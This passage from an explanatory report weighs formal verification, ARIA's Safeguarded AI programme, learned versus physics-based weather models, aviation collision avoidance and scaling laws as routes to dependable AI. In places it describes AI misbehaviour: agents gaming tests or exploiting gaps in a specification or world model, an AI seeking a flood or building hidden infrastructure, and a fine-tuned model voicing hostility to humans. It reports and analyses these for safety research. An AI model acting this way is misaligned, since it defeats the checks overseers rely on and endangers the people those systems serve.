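The tank therefore never overflows, however long the system runs. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses *u*, so it holds even if the AI is a network that nobody can interpret, or one trying to cause a flood. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many sequences of requests and disturbances.

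The proof also doesn't depend on predicting the rain, because it covers every disturbance up to 2 litres. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in the same way. A model for a driverless car could allow for a range of pedestrian behaviour, and the proof would have to cover all of it. This avoids the need for an accurate theory of how pedestrians behave, but if the model allowed for every possible movement, it might be impossible to prove that any driving was safe.

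Now suppose the tank contains 60 litres, the AI asks to add 38, and a storm adds 5 in the same step. The gate approves the request because 60 + 38 = 98, which is within its limit, but the storm raises the level to 103 and the tank overflows. The proof is still correct, but it established only that the tank cannot overflow if the disturbance never exceeds 2 litres. Engineers could lower the limit to 95 and fit a valve that removes 5 litres, but a storm that added 6 could still cause an overflow.

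Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps should hold with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum is 99% over 10 steps, 90% over 100 and 37% over 1,000. One remedy is to approve an AI for a short period and require a new proof before it continues.

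However, ε may depend on what the AI does. Suppose pouring in 38 litres at once makes waves that spill over the side, and the equation doesn't account for waves. An AI that wanted a flood would look for plans like this, where the model is wrong. An AI trained by trial and error might also find them if flooding happened to raise its score, much as coding agents learn to alter their tests. Errors that are rare in ordinary use could then become common.

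Monitoring can catch some errors in time. If a disturbance of 3 litres arrives when the tank is half full, a monitor can detect that the assumed maximum is wrong and switch control to the backup. If the first disturbance above that maximum were 5 litres and the tank were nearly full, the monitor would detect the error too late. The backup also has to be safe, since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

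### What nobody can model or measure

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that guarantees of this kind will not be available in the near term for most of the AI threats people worry about. His first example is the Mars rover Perseverance, which landed in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and about 20% of the risk comes from software, according to one analysis. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

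Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA and verifies that each sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson replies that the only precise way to predict what a new virus would do to people is to simulate the virus and a human body together. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, makes a similar objection. The speaker mentions the recent discovery of RNA that assembles itself into rectangles in the gut, for reasons biologists don't understand.

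Even a perfect model needs accurate information about the present. If the tank's gauge reads 3 litres too low, the gate will approve 38 litres when the true level is 63, and the tank will overflow without any rain. Detailed measurements of people are far harder to get. Dickson cites a project at Google that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells. They would infer that state cautiously from data.

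Harm is also hard to specify. A genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, so a rule against false statements would not prevent misinformation. One participant in the online discussion of Dickson's essay noted that programmers can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's server. The specification would have to describe everything the program might affect. The tank's specification has a similar gap, since it doesn't say where the backup valve sends the water.

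Finally, a customer has to know that a safety proof describes the actual machine they are using. Someone who buys a DNA synthesiser with such a proof would need to check that it has no hidden changes or manufacturing faults. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine it runs on. ARIA still listed this as an open problem in its 2026 thesis, which sets out the programme's aims.

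Another reader objected that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving this would require a list of those pathogens and a rule for comparing sequences, but no simulated human body. The objection is fair for this example, and such a machine would be useful. But the list would miss a new pathogen designed by an advanced AI, which is one of the cases people most fear.

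### Can approximate models be good enough?

Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Tegmark, replied that every branch of engineering already has models that are good enough to use. Mechanical engineers use equations and measured values for parts such as bearings and gears to limit the chance that a machine will fail, without simulating its atoms. He added that people can design systems so that verification is possible, rather than having to verify whatever system they are given. For example, the tank's owner could put a lid on it to keep out the rain, which would make the 2-litre limit much easier to defend.

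Omohundro also thinks the accuracy a model needs depends on who might attack the system. A rough model may be enough against an ordinary person, but a powerful AI would search for differences between the model and the machine. Human attackers already do this. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip, which can expose secret keys. A proof about the software would not rule this out if it assumed that memory keeps what programs store in it. Omohundro would extend the proofs down to the electronics, which should help, but each added layer brings its own assumptions.

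Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least puts them in writing, where others can challenge them. This is an advantage over testing, though it doesn't make the assumptions true. Dalrymple and colleagues further argue that an AI could carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough to model, so people should be able to build accurate models too.

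This second argument is weaker. An AI's model of the world can be good enough for it to cause harm in one way without covering every way it could cause harm, as a safety proof must. The model might also exist only in the AI's weights, where nobody could read it well enough to base a proof on it.

In the same discussion, Omohundro said he wants to protect software, hardware and other infrastructure against attacks by AI, which is a narrower aim than proving that a general AI will always behave well. A critic objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem, and said the risk would be highest before all AI runs on proven infrastructure.

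### The helicopter that hackers could not break into

The best evidence for verified infrastructure comes from HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter by Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, describes how HACMS built formally verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter. Expert teams of hackers tried to break it and failed. One of its verified components was seL4, a small operating-system core that controls what other programs can do.

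HACMS succeeded in a setting that suits proof. Programming languages have exact rules, so a model of a program can be almost as precise as the program itself. We have no comparable rules for the weather or the pilot. The proofs concerned the software's resistance to attack, so they did not rule out the helicopter crashing in a storm.

Verifying seL4 also took a great deal of labor, which Ammann puts at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives slightly lower figures for 2009, when 8,700 lines of code had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Few companies would do that much work to remove bugs that they could fix later.

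### ARIA's £59 million programme

Safeguarded AI aimed to go well beyond software. The Next Web (2024) reported its launch in April 2024, and in *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) ARIA committed £59 million over four years. ARIA planned to build a gatekeeper for at least one real task, such as balancing an electricity grid, and to show that it could beat existing methods on performance and robustness. It hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. It reasoned that they might agree to wait if the effort took less than 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

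By April 2025, ARIA had chosen nine British teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the gatekeeper's machine learning.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. Paying a separate team to develop them therefore seemed much less worthwhile, and he already thought ARIA would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

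ARIA later dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications as well. The programme was meant to offer an alternative to releasing high-risk AI for general use, but ARIA concluded that such AI was becoming openly available anyway. In its new thesis, published in May 2026, ARIA says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where ARIA has given £22 million to eight projects. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

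This change makes the programme more achievable but gives the proofs a different purpose. The original gatekeeper would have restrained an AI by checking its actions. Most verified software would instead help protect the rest of the world from attacks by an AI or a person using one. Verified containment for AI agents is closer to the original idea, but proving that an agent cannot leave its container does not show that its advice is safe.

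The funded teams have so far reported little that tests the original idea. The most advanced project that ARIA describes is on pharmaceutical supply chains. That team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. ARIA's account doesn't mention a gatekeeper running a real supply chain, and the demonstration that might have shown that gatekeepers work has not taken place. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of AI, so its decision is not evidence that gatekeepers fail.

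### Proof becomes cheap

Dalrymple was right to expect leading models to become good at proofs without ARIA's help. In September 2026 OpenAI settled a long-standing question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published a version of the proof in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compared this with an estimate from 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a person 40 hours. If a page of research is 20 times harder, the 166-page paper would have taken

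166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours.

OpenAI did it in 17. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because it sets human working hours against the time that many computers took. One of Cook's readers guessed that the computing cost $1 million to $2 million, about a tenth of the price of the human work. Even so, few people would ever have paid for 132,800 hours of human work.

Software proofs have grown just as quickly. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). That is 900 times as many as the seL4 proof had in 2009. But AI-written proofs may be more long-winded, and proving a few security properties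 establishes less than proving that a program does everything it should.

AI can also write the specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies existing software, decides what to prove about it and then proves it, with almost no human labour. The system produced more than 1,200 theorems about three real programs and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

### Someone still has to read the statement

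A computer can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would quickly spot the mistake in two lines of code.

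Longer statements are harder to check. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence in mathematics, where experts already know that the theorem is true and a wrong version would probably be false, and so impossible to prove. It would be less convincing for a new safety specification, because a rule that is too weak is easier to prove than the right one.

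Ammann describes a software proof that shows how this could happen. A team used AI to prove that a version of zlib, a program that compresses files, always restores a compressed file exactly. That guarantee is valuable, but a program that left files unchanged would also satisfy it. The team wanted a working compressor and built one, but an AI rewarded only for producing a program with a valid proof might submit one that compresses nothing.

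Dalrymple has argued that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. This is true of some kinds of cheating, such as when a coding agent stores the expected answers. The agent can pass a finite set of tests this way, but it could not prove that its program works for all inputs. It could still exploit anything the specification leaves out. Checkers can also have flaws, and in 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that could have let through an invalid proof.

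Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells formal verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now specification and modelling. This fits Dickson's 2024 view that AI would help with proofs, but much less with models of the physical world. ARIA is now funding tools that help people to find hidden assumptions and test a specification on unusual cases. Quick proofs make this easier, because people can change a specification and soon see what follows. An AI could prove the tank safe for any disturbance limit its owner chose, but the owner would still need rainfall records to find out whether a storm can add 5 litres.

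## Where physics-based and learned systems do the same job, which is more dependable?

Learned weather models now forecast better on average than models built on physics, and weather services increasingly combine the two. The learned models still tend to underestimate the strength of the most intense storms. They also appeared to be worse at forecasting record heat until researchers changed how they compared the forecasts. Weather provides the best evidence because both kinds of model forecast the same days and anyone can check the results. Comparisons in aircraft collision avoidance and driving are less direct. None of the systems in these three fields could resist being switched off, so the comparisons are better evidence about reliability than about loss of control.

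### Two ways to make a forecast

Physics-based and learned weather models both start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The physics model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) divides the atmosphere into a grid with points about 9 km apart and 137 levels. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate conditions at each point 450 seconds later. A ten-day forecast takes 1,920 of these steps. Clouds are often too small for the grid, so the model uses approximate formulas for them.

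ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, contains none of these equations. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan explain in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that the model learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022 and then from more recent records. It predicts the weather six hours ahead, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 predictions, each starting from the previous one.

The learned model still depends on physics. Its training data came partly from an older version of the physics model, which filled the gaps between observations. It also gets its starting conditions from a physics-based system. The developers added a few explicit rules, such as that rainfall can't be negative and snowfall can't exceed total precipitation. Pinnington and colleagues report that these rules improved the rain forecasts.

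### Better on average, and much cheaper

ECMWF put AIFS into service alongside the physics model in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20%, including for tropical cyclone tracks, and about a thousandth of the energy use per forecast. A second version, introduced in July, produces an *ensemble*, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that show the range of possible weather. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that this version improved forecasts above the surface by up to 25%, but that the physics ensemble was still better at predicting wind near the ground.

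The US weather agency, NOAA, also runs learned models. One uses 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's physics model needs for a forecast, although TechSpot notes that NOAA's figures for the new models leave out the energy used in training.

Average error can make a forecast look more useful than it is. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two towns, and nobody can tell which. A forecaster who picks one town will be exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 mm in both towns the other half, so the total squared error will be 0 or 200, with an average of 100. A forecast of 5 mm in each town scores better because its total squared error is always 50, even though it describes weather that will never happen.

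McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, found this kind of smoothing when they compared ten physics models, six learned models and three hybrids from 11 weather centres. All the learned models had too little variation at scales below about 2,000 km. The learned model with the lowest error beyond the seventh day smoothed its forecasts the most.

### Record heat

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three leading learned models on weather outside the range of their training data. They counted a record whenever a place was hotter, colder or windier than it had been in that calendar month in any year from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each grid point and time separately.

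Most of the learned models beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast over the year as a whole, but the physics forecast was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the highest value in the training data.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, replied that this comparison was unfair. Developers had trained those models to minimise squared error, so each forecast was an average of the possible outcomes, like 5 mm in both towns. The physics forecast was one possible outcome, which can be as extreme as real weather. Testing only on days when a record fell also favours a model that predicts records too often. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated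 this second problem. They checked the cases where both models forecast a record, and the physics model still did better.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead, using heat in 2022, and got the opposite result. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For WeatherNext 2, a learned model from Google, the figure was 9–17%. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every physics forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the learned models had assigned a substantial probability to temperatures close to the actual one.

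Weather services usually correct a physics ensemble statistically before using it. A standard correction reduced the share of records the ensemble missed to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. But the corrected ensemble then predicted too many records. They occurred only 72% as often as it forecast, compared with about 97% for WeatherNext 2.

The results also depend on which weather data are used. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, but only 317,268 records appeared in both. The learned models clearly outperformed the physics-based ones on one reconstruction and had mixed results on the other. They also did better when Wessel and colleagues used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although WeatherNext 2's advantage in predicting whether a record would occur was smaller, at 10–19%.

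This study covers one year and one kind of extreme, and it acknowledges that learned models may still struggle to extrapolate. But it is good evidence that explicit physics does not currently give more dependable warnings of record heat. Nobody has shown the same for record cold or wind.

### Storms stronger than any in training

The best evidence that there can be an upper limit to what a learned model predicts comes from an experiment that controlled its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every sample that contained a strong tropical cyclone, roughly Category 3 or above. They then tested it on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest kind.

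A cyclone is stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower. The strongest storms left in the training data had a pressure of about 988 hectopascals, while the Category 5 storms fell below 970. The restricted model's forecasts barely went below 980. When it started from a storm that was already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Another version, trained with the same amount of data removed at random, forecast the storms about as well as a model trained on all the data.

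All these versions were similarly accurate on ordinary weather, so the usual scores would not have shown the problem. A city that relied on the restricted model would have prepared for a moderate storm.

The model did better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, because it could then use what it had learned from storms elsewhere. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), the team reached the same conclusion about the unprecedented rain that fell on Dubai in 2024. In January 2025, AIFS forecast a rare snowfall on the US Gulf Coast four days ahead. Pinnington and colleagues take that forecast as a sign that AIFS has learned some physics, but it may likewise have relied on snowstorms in other places.

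Learned models newer than FourCastNet are much better at predicting where a cyclone will go. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of 41 cyclones in 2025. The learned model behind WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the physics ensemble did in about 90% of cases. But it underestimated peak winds in forecasts for the first several days, while the physics ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. Evacuation planners need to know both where a storm will arrive and how strong it will be.

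### When the inputs change

A learned model can also fail because of a change that seems to have little to do with it. After AIFS went into service, ECMWF updated its physics model, which changed the soil moisture estimates that AIFS starts from. AIFS then produced blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a problem ECMWF (2026) calls "Rain Pox".

A larger upgrade in May 2026 gave the physics model a better representation of sea ice and the ocean. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, found that the improved starting conditions made the existing versions of AIFS worse. Retraining it with five months of data from the new system helped, but its errors in Arctic surface temperature were still up to 30% larger than before the upgrade when they scored each version against the estimates it had started from. When they scored forecasts against observations instead,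 the learned ensemble was still generally better than the physics model in the Arctic.

ECMWF's engineers knew about this upgrade months in advance and could prepare for it, but a hospital or factory that uses a learned model might not hear when a supplier changes a sensor.

### Putting the two together

Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, let AIFS guide the large weather patterns and left the details to physics. They ran a special version of AIFS first, then added a term to the physics model's equations for temperature and wind:

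rate of change of *X* = physics − (*X* − *X*_learned) / 12 hours

If the physics model is 3 degrees warmer than AIFS over a large region, a correction term cools it by a quarter of a degree per hour. The term applies only to patterns more than about 2,000 km across, so a storm can still develop sharp local winds.

Outside the tropics, the hybrid gained 12 to 18 hours of useful forecast, so a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-and-a-half-day forecast had been. Within the tropics, it gained up to a day and a half. Very bad forecasts over Europe, North America and East Asia fell from 32 to 17 in 21 months. Forecasts of cyclone tracks improved, and the storms kept a realistic strength. The hybrid needed about 13% more computing than the physics model alone. AIFS alone was still better than the hybrid in the tropics and for rain and surface temperature.

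NeuralGCM, another hybrid, uses physics to calculate large-scale air movements and a neural network to represent what is too small for the grid (*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator*, 2025). *Subseasonal Predictability and Atmospheric Dynamics of the 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires* (2026) cites results in which NeuralGCM was at least as skillful as purely physics-based and purely learned models. In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025), it reproduced the record 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave from two to six days ahead but missed it at ten days. One heatwave is not enough evidence to rank it against other models.

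Three of the 11 centres in McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues' comparison contributed hybrids, all of which worked like ECMWF's. Hybrids are practical partly because learned models don't yet produce every kind of forecast that weather services need. NOAA's simpler combination pools the forecasts from a learned ensemble and a physics ensemble. In initial tests it consistently beat either one alone, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Pooling helps when the two models make different mistakes.

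### Collision avoidance in the air

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners have carried since the early 1990s, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and estimates how soon each could reach its own aircraft by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots could meet in 24 seconds. If the time falls below a threshold, TCAS can tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. Engineers had to add many exceptions over the years, and it became difficult to change one rule without disrupting another.

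Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that a computer calculates in advance. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and assigned penalties to collisions and alerts. The computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

For example, suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 1 point for an alert. If an alert would reduce the risk of collision from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, it reduces the expected collision penalty by 9 points, which is more than the 1-point penalty for the alert, so the system should give it. If the alert would reduce the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the reduction is only 0.09 points, and the system should not give it. In the developers' simulations, ACAS X led to fewer collisions and fewer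 unnecessary alerts than TCAS.

ACAS X is a strong example of claim B, design from theory. Engineers can read the model, change a penalty and recalculate the table. But the table's reliability depends on how accurately the model predicts what pilots will do. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew descended as TCAS instructed, while the other followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, although TCAS had told them to climb. The planes collided, killing 71 people.

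### What proofs about a network can miss

A version for drones, ACAS Xu, needed a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers. Kyle Julian and colleagues at Stanford trained neural networks to imitate an early version of the table, using only about 3 megabytes. Because this learned system was based on a readable model, researchers could state precisely what it ought to do.

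In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues built a program called Reluplex to check these 45 networks, each with 300 internal units. A unit is on when its input is positive, in which case it passes that input forward, and otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is simple arithmetic, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off. Reluplex could rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one.

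It proved, for example, that the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within specified ranges of distance and speed. It also found a case where a network broke a rule about which advice could follow a gentle left turn. Ordinary testing might never have tried that combination of inputs.

These proofs covered single pieces of advice, but a drone follows many in a row. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whole encounters and found cases where the aircraft collided, even assuming perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that flew in a straight line. The earlier proofs about the networks were correct, but none showed that the aircraft would stay apart. The collisions don't show whether the networks or the original table was at fault.

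Aviation regulators are cautious about learned components partly because the usual safety checks are hard to apply to them. Engineers normally write safety requirements, then verify and test the design against them, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes. This works only if they can define the conditions in which the system will operate. A trained network makes both steps harder, because no particular part of it corresponds to a requirement and its training data may not cover all the operating conditions.

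In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposes starting with lower-risk uses of AI. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in flight, which are much harder to approve. The European regulator, EASA, published guidance in 2024 that asks developers to define the conditions in which a neural network will operate and show that the training data represents them. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on its first proposed AI rules. Neither regulator's approach bans neural networks or requires an AI to reason from causes.

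### Why crash rates don't settle the question for cars

A traditional driverless car has separate parts that detect objects, predict how they will move and plan a path. Engineers can inspect the data passed between these parts, so after a crash they can find out whether the car failed to detect a cyclist or detected the cyclist and planned badly. An *end-to-end* system uses one network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data into driving decisions. This avoids losing information between separate parts, but it can make failures harder to diagnose.

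Waymo and Tesla only partly fit the first and second designs, though people often use them as examples. Waymo uses neural networks throughout, including ones trained together, but it keeps readable descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate layer checks the planned path. Tesla's recent software is much closer to a single learned system and relies mainly on cameras, whereas Waymo also uses radar and laser sensors.

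Waymo has the better published safety record. A 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of whom worked for Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The study covered too few miles to measure deaths separately. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so average drivers would probably have had fewer than one over the distance studied.

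Tesla has published no comparable study of its robotaxis. When it began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car and could stop it, so any crash rate from those trips reflects both the software and the employee. Tesla also withheld its crash descriptions from the public version of federal reports, which makes it hard to tell who was at fault. Its figures for customers' cars mostly cover driving supervised by a person, and they count crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint.

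Even a large difference in crash rates would not show which software design is safer, because the two companies use different sensors and maps and have operated on different roads. For example, Waymo might be safer because its lasers detect pedestrians in the dark, regardless of what kind of planner controls the braking.

### A simple planner wins, for a while

Simulators allow a fairer test because they can give every planner the same roads and the same information about other cars. In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues at the University of Tübingen tested a rule-based planner on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. The planner followed the middle of the lane on a map. It combined five speeds with three positions in the lane to get 15 options, simulated each a few seconds ahead and chose the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort.

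This rule-based planner scored 93 out of 100, while the best of the earlier learned planners tested scored 73. But on a test of how well each planner predicted what the human driver had done, it scored only 42, and several learned planners scored more than 80. As with the network that braked when it saw a brake light, copying a driver accurately did not make a planner good at driving.

The comparison favoured the rule-based planner in one respect, because its designers built it around much the same qualities that the benchmark scores. Most of the test situations were also routine. In 2024 Marcel Hallgarten and colleagues added harder ones, such as obstacles that force a car to leave its lane, and neither the rule-based nor the learned planners could handle them safely. The rule-based planner considers only three positions within its own lane, so it can't drive around a crash that blocks the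 lane.

Learned planners have since caught up on the original test. In 2024, the learned planner PLUTO slightly passed the rule-based score, but only when rules checked its proposed paths and chose among them. In 2025, the Tübingen group trained a planner by reinforcement learning in simulation, and it scored about 91 without copying human drivers. The earlier gap therefore came largely from how developers had trained the learned planners, and explicit rules were one of several ways to close it.

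## Is there a science of trained networks from which engineers could design?

Before they spend months training a large network, developers can forecast how well it will predict text, but not how it will behave. This matters for claim B, the case for designing AI from a theory of how it works, because if researchers had a good enough theory of ordinary trained networks, developers could keep using those networks and design them to be safe.

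### Alchemy, and things that grow

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told a leading machine-learning conference that the field had become alchemy. Alchemists made advances in metallurgy, dyes and glass, he said, but their theories were wrong. He thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing apps but not for systems that would help run health care.

One of his examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network and makes training faster. The usual explanation was that it stops the signals passed between layers from drifting during training. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested this by adding random drift after the rescaling step. The networks still trained about as well as those with ordinary batch normalisation, so the usual explanation was probably wrong.

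Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison insulting. He replied that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. The history of flight mostly supports him. But people died in aeroplanes while the science was still being developed, and LeCun didn't say in his reply how much risk is acceptable in the meantime.

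Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that modern AIs are grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights, but not the billions of numbers it produces, much as a biologist could read someone's entire DNA without knowing how that person will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers can't choose what a very capable AI will want.

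Better experiments on training would resolve much of Rahimi's complaint but might not resolve theirs. A farmer can forecast a harvest from rainfall and fertiliser without knowing how a plant works, and AI developers already have similar rules for forecasting.

### What scaling laws predict

The best-known rules are *scaling laws*, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

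loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The first term is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is

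1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, although it was only a quarter of the size. Engineers had used a scaling law to choose the smaller size.

The constants come from fitting curves to experiments, not from a theory. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same results in 2024 and got quite different constants, which give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla. The method still works well enough to plan expensive projects. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

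But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of rare behaviour. If a model does something disastrous once in every million tokens, and each instance adds 10 to that token's loss, the average loss rises by only 0.00001.

Trends in behaviour can also reverse as models grow. OpenAI tested whether its models could judge if a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them. Some improvements that look sudden come from gradual gains. If a model has to get ten steps right, raising its accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate from 11% to 60%. Engineers could predict that jump from the accuracy on each step, but only if they already knew which task to measure.

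In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Experts they surveyed before releasing the result rated it as highly surprising. With a working science of trained networks, those experts should have had at least some reason to expect it.

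### Theories of learning

Some theories make predictions that engineers use. One such prediction is how the size of training steps should change with a network's width. Suppose a unit adds up signals of size 1 from 1,000 others. A training step that moves every weight by 0.001 in the helpful direction changes the total by 1. In a network ten times as wide, the same step changes the total by 10, which can make training unstable, so the step has to be ten times smaller.

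Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out rules like this for the different parts of a network. The rules predict that the best settings for a narrow network will also suit a wide one, once engineers apply the corrections. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than OpenAI's published model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much computation as the full training run. Durand and Lesley similarly used model propellers to predict how full-size ones would perform.

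*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is more ambitious. It explains why a learner might suddenly switch from one way of solving a problem to another. For an ideal Bayesian learner, each type of solution has a score of approximately

*nL* + λ ln *n*,

and the learner prefers the lowest score. Here *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the average loss, and λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set. A crude solution that works with many different settings of the weights has a low λ.

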